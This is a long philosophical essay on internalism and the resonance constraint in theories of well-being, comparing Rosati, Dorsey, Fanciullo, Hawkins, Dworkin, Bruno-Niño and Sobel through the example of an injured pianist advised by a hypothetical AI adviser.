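Another of Sarch's examples shows a drawback of the principle. He constructs a theory to satisfy two-tier internalism. On this theory, a person's good is the satisfaction of the desires she would have for herself under conditions she respects. Under those conditions, a man named Jerry wants love, knowledge, health and happiness for himself. Sarch says that the theory fails even here, because Jerry does not also want "the satisfaction of the desires I would have under those conditions". But if Jerry got all four things, he would have everything he cared about from the standpoint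 he respects, so it is hard to see how he would be alienated from his good. A designer who adopts the requirement should therefore apply it to the concrete things an adviser recommends, such as a teaching post, and not to the general description under which a theory counts them as good.

Sarch also mentions two problems that he thinks further work could solve. Someone who has never wondered which conditions matter may not care what she would want under any of them, and then nothing could be good for her. Someone else may be convinced that ten days of fasting give him special insight, and so respect what he would want when delirious with hunger. The second problem is less serious than it looks, because passing both tiers does not make anything good for a person. The faster's belief only stops the requirement from excluding what he would want when delirious.

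### Dorsey's reason for fit

Other philosophers accept a broader requirement that a person's good must resonate with her, without relying on Rosati's arguments. Dorsey (2017), in *Why should Welfare ‘Fit’?*, observes that almost everyone finds a requirement of this kind plausible, but that there is surprisingly little reason to believe it. He defends it with what he calls the "relationship to value" argument, which draws partly on what it is to be a valuer and on the peculiar relationship between valuing agents and the objects of value.

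Unlike a thermometer, which responds to heat but values nothing, a person treats some things as worth having or protecting and organizes her life around them. If a person's good is what has value for her as a valuer, then something she could never value does not seem to be part of it.

This kind of argument improves on bare intuition because opponents can examine its premises. The most doubtful premise is that benefiting from something requires the ability to value it. Newborn babies can do well or badly, though they probably do not value anything in any sense beyond wanting or enjoying it. A defender could restrict the requirement to people who can value things, but would then have to explain why gaining this ability should prevent a person from benefiting in ways she could before.

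### How much alienation any theory must allow

Even a well-supported requirement may not prevent alienation, which Alwood argues every theory of well-being has to allow. He imagines John, who believes that nothing benefits him unless it brings him closer to God. John agrees that many of his ordinary desires have been satisfied but insists that this does nothing for him, and a desire theorist has to conclude that he is wrong.

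Alwood then supposes that the error is systematic. John's attachment to a mistaken ideology leads him to misjudge his interests repeatedly, until he seems incapable of recognizing when he benefits. His emotions may be just as detached from his real gains. Alwood concludes that John is alienated from his own good, and that the point does not depend on the desire theory, because whichever theory is correct, a person could be dogmatically convinced of a different one.

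The first part of the example is about John's beliefs, and a person can care about something without judging that it benefits her. John may enjoy a good meal very much while denying that it does him any good. An internalist can say that John is mistaken about well-being but not alienated in the way that worried Rosati. The example is stronger when John is also emotionally detached. But if he feels nothing when he gets what he supposedly wanted, and would not have missed it, the desire theorist may doubt that he wanted it.

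Alwood's distinction between complete and substantial alienation suggests an answer for subjectivists, who hold that a person's good depends on her attitudes. They can admit that a person may be substantially alienated from her good, as John is, but deny that she can be completely alienated from it. If she wants something and gets it, at least one of her attitudes connects her with it. Alwood finds it plausible to require only that a person not be completely alienated from her good. But he points out that hedonists can accept this weaker requirement too, even if they think pleasure is good for people whatever their attitudes to it, because pleasure also seems to be something from which a person cannot be completely alienated.

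Desire theories face a further difficulty about time. As Alwood reports, Willem van der Deijl examined when a benefit occurs and when it has to resonate with the person. Suppose Ines would come to love teaching after three years, and teaching would satisfy more of her desires over her whole life than anything else would. A theory that adds up satisfied desires over a lifetime then implies that teaching is best for her. But the prospect does not attract her now, when she has to choose. If a theory fails whenever it recommends a future that does not attract the person, this desire theory fails the test that its supporters use against their rivals.

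The best subjectivist answer is that the person must be attracted to the benefit when she receives it. Ines will benefit from teaching in the years when she wants to teach, so she will never receive a benefit that doesn't attract her. This answer rules out a life full of supposed goods that the person never welcomes, which some objective theories permit. But it no longer guarantees that her good can motivate her when she is making the decision. Van der Deijl objects that the aim of avoiding alienation cannot support a requirement that permits this much of it. Alwood agrees that subjectivists would be mistaken to defend the requirement that way, but does not assume that they have to.

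A favourable attitude may also coexist with a stronger unfavourable one. Ines might care a little that her informed self wants her to teach but hate the idea of teaching. *The new internalism about prudential value* argues that existing forms of internalism overlook such cases, and proposes that a thing is basically good for a person only if her attitude towards it is positive on balance.

### Claims about a person's good and rules for acting on them

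None of Rosati's five arguments establishes the two-tier requirement, and Sarch's inconsistency argument does not refute it, so the dispute is still open. It would be premature for a designer to say that an AI adviser's verdict about what is good for a user must be wrong unless the user could come to care about it. It would be equally premature to build an adviser on the assumption that the user's attitudes are irrelevant to her good.

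The designer also has to decide when the adviser, or anyone relying on it, may act on such a verdict. Medicine already separates whether a treatment is good for a patient from whether a doctor may give it. An operation may be good for a patient who refuses it, but a surgeon still may not normally perform it without her consent. Consent also does not make an operation good for the patient, because a patient whose surgeon has misread the scan has agreed to something harmful.

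Some considerations behind Rosati's arguments provide stronger support for a rule about how to act than for a claim about what is good for a person. Respect for self-government is a reason to leave a decision to the person whose life it affects, even if she decides badly. We can also reasonably expect anyone who wants to interfere in her life to justify this to her. A further reason to leave the decision to her is that the adviser may have wrongly predicted what her informed self would want. A designer can accept all of this while remaining undecided about internalism.

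The truth of internalism would not settle the matter either. Teaching might pass both tiers and actually be best for Ines without giving an adviser permission to cancel her concerts.

So a designer can impose the requirement as a limit on what the adviser does and leave it out of the definition of what is good for the user. Such an adviser could tell Ines that she would probably be better off teaching, explain how confident it is and why, and change her bookings only if she asks.

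## Choosing which attitude counts, toward what, and when

A designer who adopts a requirement of this kind, which philosophers usually call the resonance constraint, still has to say what would satisfy it. Van der Deijl (2022) describes the constraint in *Can desire-satisfaction alienate our good?* as the idea that nothing can be of ultimate value to a person unless she finds it appealing or attractive.

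To apply even this short statement to Ines, the injured pianist, the designer has to make four choices:

- **The attitude.** Ines might enjoy giving lessons without thinking them worthwhile, or think them worthwhile without enjoying them.
- **The object.** She might care about teaching itself, about something that comes with it, such as the company of her pupils, or only about what her informed self would want.
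- **The time.** She might dread teaching when she has to decide and love it five years later.
- **The conditions.** Her attitudes might count as they are, or only as they would be if she knew more or reasoned better.

### Valuing the thing itself

On Dorsey's demanding version, something is good for a person only if she takes a valuing attitude "of the right sort" towards that thing itself. So if Ines values music but not teaching, her love of music does not make teaching good for her.

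*The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments Against Judgment Subjectivism* (Kelley 2021) explains why Dorsey requires valuing when wanting might seem to be enough. A recovering addict may badly want a drug without valuing taking it. Dorsey thinks it would be intolerably alienating to tell him that the drug is good for him when taking it conflicts with his values. A designer who measures what users care about by what they keep coming back to would mistakenly count cravings like this one.

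Dorsey also holds that to value something, in the sense relevant to well-being, is to believe under suitable conditions that it is good for oneself. The two conditions are coherence and full consideration. Someone might believe that being a philosopher is good for her, but not believe this of any of the activities that make up a philosopher's work. Coherence requires that what she values depend on what she would believe if she resolved the conflict. Someone else might think that being a philosopher is good for her because she expects it to bring fame and fortune. Under full consideration, her belief counts only if she would still hold it after considering the relevant ways a philosopher's life might go.

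Dorsey counts only self-interested valuing. He may, for example, value the healing of a stranger's broken leg without regarding it as part of his own good. This restriction addresses a case that passes both of Rosati's tiers. Ines cares about keeping an expensive promise to her old teacher, but she may value keeping it for the teacher's sake and not for her own.

Kelley objects to the theory with the example of Felicity, a philosophy professor. In a graduate school seminar, Felicity became convinced that nothing is ever good or bad for anyone. She went on to have a happy marriage, children who loved her, a successful career and many friends. She became an expert pianist and died painlessly at eighty-five with her family around her. Her beliefs about her own good were coherent, because she had none, and full consideration would not have changed her mind. If valuing is a kind of belief about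 one's own good, Felicity valued nothing, and the theory implies that nothing benefited her after that seminar.

Mallory took a similar seminar and reached the same conclusion. Her captors in a secret prison torture her daily until she dies. If we extend the theory to harm in the natural way, it implies that nothing in the prison is bad for her, and that Felicity's later life is no better for Felicity than Mallory's is for Mallory.

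These examples show decisively that a person can benefit from something without holding a belief about her own good. They do less damage to the requirement that she value it, because Felicity plainly valued her family and her music in the ordinary sense. Dorsey's formula could survive with a different account of valuing that lets a person value her family without holding any opinion about well-being.

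### Feeling something in connection with it

Fanciullo objects to making well-being depend on valuing at all. Infants, cats and dogs do not seem able to value anything, yet happiness and health are good for them. Fanciullo also doubts that we mean something radically different when we say that happiness is good for a baby and good for ourselves, which counts against proposing one theory of well-being for infants and animals and another for adults.

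Fanciullo also imagines an adult who constantly enjoys eating, dancing, reading or playing, but who never has a valuing attitude towards these experiences. On Dorsey's version, the enjoyment cannot be good for him. If his life contains nothing else of value to him, it is no better than a life spent staring at a wall without emotion. Fanciullo finds it much more plausible that the enjoyment makes his life at least somewhat better.

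If valuing involves a considered judgment, it is easy to imagine someone who dances with delight every evening and doesn't value it, though a defender of Dorsey might doubt this. The dancer may have grown up believing that dancing is frivolous, and may still believe it when he comes home happy.

Fanciullo returns to Railton's remark that a person's good must have a connection with what that person finds compelling or attractive. Fanciullo thinks philosophers who read this as Dorsey does change it in two ways. They substitute valuing for being engaged, and an attitude toward the good thing itself for "a connection".

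Fanciullo first considers replacing valuing with motivation. He rejects this because of Warren Quinn's character Radio Man, who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees that is off. Radio Man does not want to hear anything and sees nothing appealing in turning the radios on. He has a motive of a kind, but turning on a radio does not benefit him. Ann, whose job feels tedious and meaningless, is similar. She must be motivated to attend a pointless meeting, because she goes, but that motivation does not connect her with her job in a way that would make it good for her.

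Both of them lack any positive feeling about what they are doing. Fanciullo calls the missing element affective engagement, a broad term that includes enjoyment, liking, sensory pleasure, certain moods, and desires felt as attraction. According to his Engagement Constraint, a thing is intrinsically good for someone only if her having it involves her having positive feelings in connection with it.

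The feelings do not have to be about the thing itself. Otherwise, enjoyment could be good for someone only if she also had a positive feeling about her enjoyment, which would be an odd requirement. Someone who does not value friendship may still have had much joy and affection from his friends. Fanciullo thinks we can say that those friendships were good for him without alienating him from his good. We cannot say the same of Ann's job, family or religion, because she has no positive feelings connected with any of them.

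The constraint excludes some things often thought to be good for a person, such as knowledge she feels nothing about or the satisfaction of a desire like Radio Man's. Fanciullo accepts that it also implies nothing could be good for a creature without feelings, even one that pursued serious intellectual and moral goals.

The word "involves" causes more trouble. If having a thing must guarantee positive feelings, friendship may pass, but a teaching post fails for everyone, because anyone can hold one without enjoying any part of it. If the feelings need only accompany the thing, the constraint is too easy to satisfy, since Ann's job would pass if she liked the biscuits at the meetings. A designer using Fanciullo's version therefore needs a reading between these two. The feelings should arise from what makes the thing the kind of thing it is, so that fondness for pupils would count in favour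 of teaching but fondness for the staff-room coffee would not.

### Responding when the good arrives

Hawkins specifies the time at which a person has to respond. She begins with the example of Samia, a newspaper writer. Various people claim that being a writer is intrinsically good for Samia as she is now. But Samia gets no pleasure from writing, and it leaves her depressed and drained. Some people persist with work they do not enjoy because they think it matters, but Samia sees no value in hers and does it only to earn a living. Hawkins finds it incredibly hard to believe that writing is intrinsically good for her.

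The example suggests what Hawkins calls the simple constraint, or SC. Something can be a basic intrinsic good (good in itself, not as a means) for a person at a certain time only if she responds positively to it in some way at that time. The response must be psychological and at least partly conscious, but it can be a pleasant sensation, a feeling or a favourable judgment.

SC is too strict about relationships. A friendship may be good for someone for thirty years, even though she doesn't respond to it at every moment. Hawkins compares this with her belief about where she was born, which she has held for years and hardly ever thinks about. Valuing a friend takes more than that, since we would doubt that someone valued a friend she rarely thought of. Hawkins therefore introduces "positive engagement", a lasting attitude that shows itself in actual positive responses with some regularity. The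 second version, SC2, is satisfied if the person either responds positively at the time or has a positive engagement that still holds.

SC2 still seems to require the person to be aware of everything that is good for her, which most philosophers of well-being deny. A novelist may want readers abroad and have them without ever finding out. On a standard desire theory, this benefits her. Hawkins leaves room for such cases in her final version, SC3, under which a thing can be a basic intrinsic good for a person at a certain time only if:

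1. she is aware of it then, and she responds positively to it or has an ongoing positive engagement with it; or
2. she is unaware of it then, but would have responded positively if she had been aware of it.

The second clause idealizes very little, because the situation it describes differs from the real one only in that the person knows about the thing. The novelist only has to be someone who would have been pleased by the news; she does not need full information or a different temperament. Without the clause, a theory could imply that a person benefits from something she would regard as deeply bad if she knew about it.

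SC3 allows the dancer's enjoyment to count, since any positive response will do, and it doesn't exclude infants. But unlike Fanciullo, Hawkins normally requires the response to be to the good thing itself, which creates a difficulty about pleasure. On one view, pleasure is a sensation that people welcome, and it easily satisfies SC3. On another, pleasure is the sensation together with the welcoming of it, so a person would have to welcome her own welcoming. Hawkins suggests that someone who holds the second view could modify SC3 so that a mental state qualifies if the welcoming is already part of it. This change brings SC3 close to Fanciullo's looser connection.

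SC3 has a harsher consequence for people with severe depression. If a man cannot respond positively to his family's love, that love is not intrinsically good for him while his condition lasts. Hawkins accepts this and thinks it helps explain why depression is so bad. She adds that his family still has strong reasons to love and support him, because doing so may get him into treatment and some of their affection may eventually reach him.

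### Why future benefits need not attract anyone

This answer depends on Hawkins's distinction between realized good, which benefits a person now, and potential good, which would benefit her if things went differently. Treatment can be a good choice for the depressed man even if nothing about it appeals to him. For Hawkins, a choice is good if it moves a person towards one of the better ways her life could continue. The value of such a choice is instrumental, so SC3 does not apply to it directly. Maria, another of Hawkins's examples, is a talented beginner who would thrive as a writer if she could get through the excruciating first years. It is good for her to keep going, although she gets nothing positive from writing yet.

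Hawkins then argues that facts about a person's potential good need not motivate that person at all. To test this, she imagines telling someone only what a possible future would contain and what living it would be like. She leaves out the claim that this future would be good, because including it would test judgment internalism instead.

Maud, a religious ascetic, believes that pleasures come from the devil. If hedonism is true, the best life for Maud would contain far more pleasure. To reach it, she would have to change her religious outlook, though she could remain religious. Hawkins thinks that an accurate forecast of that pleasure would give Maud no motivation to change.

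This might only show that hedonism is false, so Hawkins offers a second example that assumes there are several goods, including art, other achievements and relationships. Martha is an artist with recurrent depression, and she rightly suspects that her depressive spells improve her work. A medication would end them, but it would also alter her personality slightly and make her much less creative. On it, she could have healthy relationships, which are impossible for her now, and succeed in other gratifying pursuits. Suppose this would be the best life open to her. Even between depressive spells, when she is thinking clearly, Martha may be completely unmoved by the facts about that life, because she does not identify with the person she would become.

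An internalist can refuse to suppose this. She may say that the medicated life would be best for the woman Martha would become, and that whether it would be best for Martha is the point in dispute. The two examples therefore cannot prove that potential good need not motivate anyone, but they do limit what an internalist who insists on motivation can say. She must either hold that Maud's and Martha's potential good extends no further than their present outlooks allow, or find an indirect link between good and motivation, such as Rosati's, which Hawkins also rejects.

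Hawkins still links potential good to the person, because a path through life is good only if it eventually leads to things that the person responds to positively. If the medicated Martha would find her relationships and her new work as empty as Samia finds writing, the medication was not a good choice after all. So Martha has to welcome at least part of the new life when it comes, even if she did not want it beforehand.

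For a designer, the main weakness of SC3 is that it ignores how a response came about. If a hypnotist made Ines love counting tiles, she would respond positively to the tiles, so SC3 would not rule out that they were good for her at that time. Hawkins could answer that SC3 is only a necessary condition, so the correct theory of well-being might exclude the tiles on other grounds. But if a designer gave an AI adviser SC3 as its only limit, the adviser could satisfy it by influencing Ines until she liked what it had recommended.

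### Endorsement that is a person's own

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin considered how favourable attitudes come about. In *Sovereign Virtue* (2000), he argued that nothing improves a person's life unless she endorses it. For example, being loved by many people adds little to the value of a misanthrope's life if he thinks their love worthless.

Dworkin argued against what he called critical paternalism, or making someone live in a way that others consider better for him. Wilkinson (2003), in *Against Dworkin's Endorsement Constraint*, sums up the argument as the claim that such paternalism is self-defeating. A government might force a man to attend church for the good of his soul, but if he never endorses going, his life is no better for it.

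A paternalist may reply that people often come to endorse what others forced on them. Dworkin granted that a child whose parents make him practise an instrument may later agree that it improved his life. But he accepted later endorsement only when the coercion was brief and mild enough to leave the person's choices largely intact if the endorsement never came. The endorsement also had to be genuinely the person's own, so it did not count if someone had hypnotized, brainwashed or frightened him into it, or had otherwise weakened his ability to reflect on whether the change was a good one.

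Under these conditions, Ines's hypnotically induced love of counting tiles would count for nothing. So would her agreement to teach if the adviser had frightened her into it by exaggerating the risk to her hand.

Wilkinson rejects the endorsement constraint, arguing that for certain kinds of important mistakes it is either incredible or too narrow to exclude as much paternalism as Dworkin wanted. Suppose a man is giving his savings and his best years to a fraudulent healer. His sister stops him, and he resents her for the rest of his life. If nothing can improve his life without his endorsement, she did him no good, which is very hard to believe. Dworkin could avoid this conclusion by requiring endorsement only for adding something good to a life, not for removing something bad. But most paternalists can describe what they do as saving people from something bad, so his argument would then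 fail to exclude a great deal of paternalism.

According to Wilkinson, the constraint also has trouble with changes of mind. A woman might endorse her career for thirty years and repudiate it in the week she retires. If her final judgment decides, thirty satisfying years lose their value because she changed her mind at the end. If her earlier judgments decide, a defender of the constraint has to explain why her most experienced view counts for less. SC3 avoids this problem because her response in each year bears only on what was good for her in that year.

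Wilkinson's dilemma is a strong reason not to treat endorsement as necessary for every improvement in a life. But a designer can add Dworkin's conditions on genuineness to any other version without adopting the rest of his theory. Adding them to SC3 would stop an adviser from passing the test by manipulating the user.

### Believing that something is good for oneself

Someone can endorse a thing of her own accord as part of a good life and still feel nothing for it. A designer therefore has to decide whether judgment without feeling is enough.

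Bruno-Niño (2023), in *The Power of Belief*, argues that if a person believes that something is good for her, it resonates with her. Bruno-Niño defends this cognitive kind of resonance in addition to the motivational kind, though philosophers widely assume that a thing resonates with a person only if it motivates her. The belief may be false, so the thing may not actually be good for her, but it clearly has some connection to her. If Ines already believed that teaching was good for her, an adviser who told her so would only be repeating her own opinion.

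Opponents reply with cases in which a person believes that something is good for her but is still alienated from it. Suppose the adviser's evidence convinces Ines that teaching is good for her, but she dreads the lessons, and the conclusion seems to her like a correct statement about somebody else. If nothing can be good for a person while she is alienated from it, her belief is not enough to make teaching good for her. Improving the conditions under which she forms the belief does not obviously help, because she can be well informed and consistent and still feel nothing for teaching.

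The disagreement is partly about what alienation is. In Alwood's terms, the convinced Ines is substantially but not completely alienated from teaching, since one of her attitudes favours it. But the case for resonance rests largely on people like Ann, whose religion shames and demeans her. If her priest persuaded her that the religion is good for her, it would seem no less wrong to insist that she benefits from it. Bruno-Niño could answer that the religion now resonates with Ann but fails to benefit her for some other reason. Resonance would then no longer explain why it is wrong to insist that she benefits, and explaining this was the main reason for introducing resonance.

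Bruno-Niño also uses cognitive resonance to defend objectivism, the view that some things are good for people whatever their attitudes. If there are facts about a person's well-being, then a fully informed person who reasoned well would form true beliefs about her own well-being. So whatever is good for a person would resonate with her idealized self. Bruno-Niño concludes that objectivists can deal with alienation just as well as subjectivists who appeal to idealization can.

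The comparison with these subjectivists is fair, since they also rely on the responses of an improved person. But the objectivist's defence makes the test too easy to pass. Suppose a theory implies that Ann's religion is good for her. If the theory is true, a fully informed Ann who reasoned well would believe it, so the religion would resonate with her. Any theory could pass this test if we assume it is true, so a designer could not use the test to exclude anything.

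### How the verdict on Ines changes

The table compares the main versions. Each states a condition that a person's good has to meet, except Bruno-Niño's, which states one way a thing can resonate with her.

| Version | Attitude | Toward what | When | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosati | Caring, in a broad sense | The thing itself (informed self); what the informed self would want (actual person) | While reflecting on her good | Improved conditions C, then ordinary optimal conditions |
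| Dorsey | Valuing | The thing itself | Not specified in the formula | On his account of valuing, coherent beliefs and full consideration |
| Fanciullo | Positive feeling | The thing or something connected with it | While she has it | As she actually is |
| Hawkins | Any positive response or ongoing engagement | The thing itself | While it is benefiting her | As she actually is, but aware of the thing |
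| Bruno-Niño | Belief that the thing is good for her | The thing itself | When she believes it | As she actually is, or fully informed and reasoning well |
| Dworkin | Endorsement | A part of her life | At the time or later | Reached by her own reflection, without manipulation |

Two further versions of Ines show how much depends on these choices. In both, her informed self would want her to teach.

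The first Ines is unconvinced. She has no wish to teach and does not care what her informed self would want. If she took a teaching job anyway, she would dislike the first two years. In the third, she would grow fond of her pupils, though the lessons would still bore her. From the fifth year on, she would enjoy teaching itself. But no matter how fully she considered it, she would always regard teaching as a poor substitute for the stage, and she would never value it, endorse it or believe it was good for her.

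The second Ines cares what her informed self would want, and after careful thought of her own she concludes that teaching is good for her and worth doing. She keeps this opinion throughout her career and often calls it to mind, but she never has a pleasant feeling in connection with the work.

| Version | Could teaching be good for the unconvinced Ines? | Could it be good for the convinced Ines? |
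|---|---|---|
| Rosati | Not on the basis of what she would want with full information | Yes |
| Dorsey | No | Yes |
| Fanciullo | Yes, from the third year | No |
| Hawkins | Yes, from the fifth year | Yes |
| Bruno-Niño | Her actual beliefs give it no resonance | It resonates with her |
| Dworkin | No | Yes |

For the unconvinced Ines, Fanciullo and Hawkins differ by two years because fondness for pupils is a feeling connected with teaching but not a response to teaching itself. For the convinced Ines, they differ because Hawkins counts a favourable judgment as a positive response, while Fanciullo requires feeling. Fanciullo's version seems better here, since it is hard to believe that forty joyless years of teaching would be intrinsically good for Ines just because she approved of them. But Hawkins's version can explain why a dedicated campaigner may gain something from grim work that she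 never enjoys.

The choice of time matters most for the unconvinced Ines. Rosati asks about her attitudes when she is deciding, whereas Hawkins asks about her response once she is teaching. A designer can use one time to judge whether a post would benefit her and another to decide whether the adviser may act. A forecast that Ines would enjoy teaching from the fifth year is relevant to whether the post would benefit her, but it does not show that she cares about teaching now.

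## Choosing the conditions that give idealized advice its authority

Rosati asks what Ines, the injured pianist, cares about while she is deciding, but doesn't specify which improved version of herself Ines should consult. Rosati's formula only requires that Ines, thinking as well as she normally can, would care about what she would want under conditions C. Hawkins argues that no choice of C can meet all the requirements of the second tier.

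### Two demands on the same conditions

Hawkins calls the ideal conditions C* and thinks they must meet two demands. A person under C* must reliably want for her actual self whatever is really good for her, because otherwise the requirement would exclude genuine goods. Everyone thinking calmly must also regard C* as authoritative. If someone does not, she may not care what she would want under C*, and the second tier fails for her.

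Hawkins doubts that any conditions a human being could occupy would meet even the demand for reliability. But in her main argument she assumes for the sake of discussion that some do. People would still disagree about which conditions to trust. Many calm, sober people give authority to judgments made with little information or poor reasoning, and nobody could easily talk all of them out of it. Because two-tier internalism states a necessary condition, even one such person could be a counterexample.

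Loeb (1995) argued earlier, in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, that no single theory could do justice both to a person's link with her own motives and to the superiority of informed motives. Hawkins locates this conflict in the choice of idealized conditions rather than in theories of well-being.

Hawkins again uses the examples of Maud, the ascetic who believes that pleasures come from the devil, and Martha, the artist whose depressive spells improve her work. Each has her own set of trusted conditions, which Hawkins does not describe. Suppose Maud trusts what she would want after long prayer and study, away from temptation. Martha trusts what she would want if she knew every medical fact but kept her present temperament, because she thinks that without it she could not tell what her art is worth.

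Suppose also that Maud would be best off with a new, more pleasant life and Martha with a new, medicated one, and that each would want that life if she knew from experience what it was like.

| Conditions | Would she want the new life for herself under them? | Does she, thinking calmly, care what she would want under them? |
|---|---|---|
| Maud, after experiencing the pleasures | Yes | No |
| Maud, after prayer and study | No | Yes |
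| Martha, after experiencing the medicated life | Yes | No |
| Martha, with the medical facts and her present temperament | No | Yes |

The new life passes both tiers only if the same conditions get a "yes" in both columns, and no conditions do for either woman. If the new life would still be best for them, two-tier internalism is false.

### Letting each person have her own conditions

Hawkins asks for one set of conditions that everyone accepts, but Rosati's formula lets the conditions vary from person to person, so disagreement about them is harmless in itself. Martha and Maud can respect different conditions, as long as each respects some under which she would want what is good for her. For example, one man may trust his judgment after a night's sleep and another after a talk with his brother, and both may end up wanting the right things.

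Hawkins also makes the disagreement look more common than it would be under Rosati's stricter definition of ordinary optimal conditions. For example, Martha may assume that every artist who takes the medication regrets it. If the local library has memoirs by painters who were glad they took it, she has overlooked readily available information. Her present distrust then does not count, and Rosati would ask what she would care about after reading the memoirs.

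These points do not help with Maud. She is calm and consistent, and she has read accounts by people who gave up asceticism. She thinks they wrote what one would expect from people captured by pleasure. Rosati could say that a rational person would respect what she would want after experiencing the pleasures, but this would build the right answer into the definition of "rational". The second tier could then no longer help anyone decide which conditions to trust.

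So a weaker version of Hawkins's claim survives. A person would not necessarily want what is good for her, even under the conditions she respects. Hawkins writes that the link is "highly contingent" even in the best case.

This refutes two-tier internalism only if the more pleasant life would be best for Maud, and an internalist can deny that. The denial is harder to defend if we suppose Maud has a twin with the same capacity for enjoyment and the same prospects outside the ascetic life, but who respects what she would want after trying a few pleasures. On Rosati's view, a pleasant life could be good for the twin but not for Maud, if no other conditions satisfy both tiers for Maud. Yet the sisters would differ only in which judgments they trust. If Maud's distrust is a mistake, it is hard to see why it should limit what is good for her.

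Misplaced trust, like that of a man who expects ten days of fasting to give him insight, has a milder effect, because the correct theory of well-being may still rule out what the requirement allows. An AI adviser that took its recommendations directly from whatever conditions the user trusts would lack this protection, and any misplaced trust would shape its advice.

### Why one adviser cannot know every life from the inside

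Some conditions might be so good that anyone who understood them would respect them. The obvious candidate is complete knowledge of what every life open to a person would be like. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this approach is unworkable, and Rosati reached a similar conclusion the next year.

In the LessWrong post *Against utilitarianism*, gwern reconstructs Sobel's argument as a series of cases. In one case, the idealized adviser learns about lives without living them, so she misses whatever only experience can reveal. For example, someone who has never lost anybody may read a great deal about grief and still not know what it is like. A reader of the post objects that this step may rest on a well-known fallacy about Mary, an imaginary scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has never seen colour. Philosophers disagree about whether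 Mary learns a new fact when she first sees red. If she does not, a complete description of a life might be enough for the adviser.

Suppose instead that the adviser lives the lives one after another and remembers them all. Her memories will then change the later lives. Ines, for example, might once have become a village organist who never played anywhere larger and was content. An adviser who remembers the great concert halls does not find out what this life is like for a woman without such memories. If she lives it exactly as the organist would, she cannot have those memories, and so cannot compare the two lives while living it.

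Sobel also considers an adviser with amnesia, who forgets each life before she begins the next and recovers all the memories at the end. This lets her live each life as it would really be. But the organist and the concert pianist may each pity the other. When her memories return, the adviser has both judgments and no obvious way to decide between them.

Rosati argues that nobody could fully have all the traits that her Ideal Advisor's bird's-eye viewpoint would require. A shy scholar and a bold salesman would notice and enjoy different things at the same dinner party. An adviser would have to be shy to appreciate the scholar's life as the scholar does, and bold to appreciate the salesman's life as the salesman does, and nobody can fully be both at once. Rosati cites Allan Gibbard, who defends a nineteenth-century view, shared by Sidgwick, that the problem of comparing benefits to different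 people arises just as much for different stages or versions of one person.

In *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Murphy (1999) reports another of Sobel's worries, that idealization removes limitations that help shape people's capacity to value things. Ines may treasure her next concert because she knows few remain. An adviser who has lived through thousands of careers might not see why one more concert matters so much. Murphy compares this worry with a complaint about Rawls's theory of justice, in which imaginary people choose principles without knowing their place in society. Critics say these people are too detached from the particular circumstances that make a decision possible.

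### Replies to the impossibility argument

The post *Against utilitarianism* rejects Sobel's demand that the adviser never make a mistake. gwern thinks no ethical system could meet this demand. Suppose a bomb will destroy a planet if a certain program ever stops running. No general method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop, so any ethical system could face a version of this case that it gets wrong. If Sobel's argument counts against idealized advisers, it also counts against every other way of making moral decisions. An adviser allowed to make mistakes could compare lives roughly, in pairs, much as people compare flavours of ice cream.

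This reply works if the adviser is only a method for estimating what is good for someone. It does not defend a full-information account, on which the adviser's verdict makes something good for her. David Enoch, quoted in a reader's comment on the same post, illustrates the difference with a watch. People keep a watch's battery charged because the time does not depend on the watch. If the correct time were whatever the watch displayed, a flat battery could not make the watch wrong. Similarly, if the adviser's verdict determines what is good for Ines, no further fact could show whether the organist or the pianist judged correctly.

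Another reader of the post suggests that some lives may be incomparable. Just as a good definition of baldness leaves some cases undecided, a good theory of well-being may leave some pairs of lives unranked. This is plausible when two lives are close. But the pianist and the organist may each be convinced that the other is wasting her life, and a theory that leaves lives unranked whenever informed judgments conflict this strongly would be little help with major decisions.

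Other philosophers deny that the adviser has to take up the viewpoint of each life. According to gwern's survey, Anton Tupa argued in a 2006 doctoral thesis that an adviser could assess a life from facts about it, because knowing what an experience is like is not evaluative in any important sense. Beaulieu thought an adviser with a good enough memory could appreciate viewpoints that differ from her own. This may be true of similar lives, but an adviser could remember that she once loved village life and no longer be able to see its appeal.

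Murphy suggests that a theory could escape these criticisms if it required less information, as Norlin (1995) also allowed. But Loeb pointed out that if the adviser knows only the science of the person's own day, what is good for the person depends on what scientists happen to have discovered. In the 1920s, for example, some people drank radium tonics for their health. An adviser limited to what was then known might have approved, and the theory would then imply that the tonics were good for the people they poisoned.

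Rosati can accept modest conditions more easily, because she uses C only to test what can be good for a person, not to define it. But many different conditions count as modest. One improved version of Ines might know the medical facts and keep her love of the stage, while another might have spent years with pupils and lost that love. Both know more than Ines does, but they may disagree about whether she should teach, and she still has to decide which of them to trust.

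### Trusting the ideal a person can embrace

Near the end of *Internalism and the Good for a Person*, Rosati suggests that the choice of conditions depends on which ideal of the person someone can embrace. A woman who admires openness to experience will trust what she would want after trying things for herself. If she admires loyalty, she may give more weight to what she would want after reflecting on her existing commitments. The suggestion is antirealist in the sense that no fact independent of people's ideals makes one set of conditions right.

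This would explain why Martha and Maud trust different conditions without treating either as confused. It also makes the second tier easier to satisfy, because if Maud embraces an ideal, she will probably care what she would want if she lived up to it.

Whether Maud can be wrong about whom to trust depends on which changes of ideal count as ones she can make. She now embraces an ideal of self-denial, but it need not be final, since she might embrace another if she came to know someone who was both devout and cheerful. A hypnotist could also get her to embrace a new ideal, so Rosati needs to specify which changes count. If only the changes Maud would make under ordinary optimal conditions count, she can be wrong about her ideal only in ways that calm thought and readily available information would correct.

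### Giving the actual person the choice

Another solution starts by assuming that a person has many ideal selves. Improving Ines in different ways might produce a teacher, a composer and a campaigner for injured musicians. All three would be informed and consistent, but each would give her different advice.

A vote among Ines's ideal selves might not settle their disagreement, because they might tie, and different voting rules can produce different winners. Even if teaching won clearly, they might have chosen it for different and possibly conflicting reasons. Ines could understand the result and still have no motivation to follow it.

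She could instead follow the ideal self who most resembles her as she is now. This would be less alienating, but idealization was meant to correct her present mistakes, so resemblance does not seem to be a good reason to give one adviser more authority than another.

Under the proposed solution, Ines should follow the advice of the ideal self she would choose if she were aware of all her possible ideal selves. That self acts as her trustee, using its own judgment about her interests instead of just carrying out her present wishes. People already think somewhat like this when they turn down a powerful job because they do not want to become the sort of person who would succeed in it.

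This solution allows Ines to make some mistakes. She may guess wrongly which ideal self she would choose. She may also commit herself to composing, spend her savings on it, and then follow the advice the teacher would have given her before she committed. Her circumstances and commitments will have changed by then, so that advice may no longer come from any of her ideal selves.

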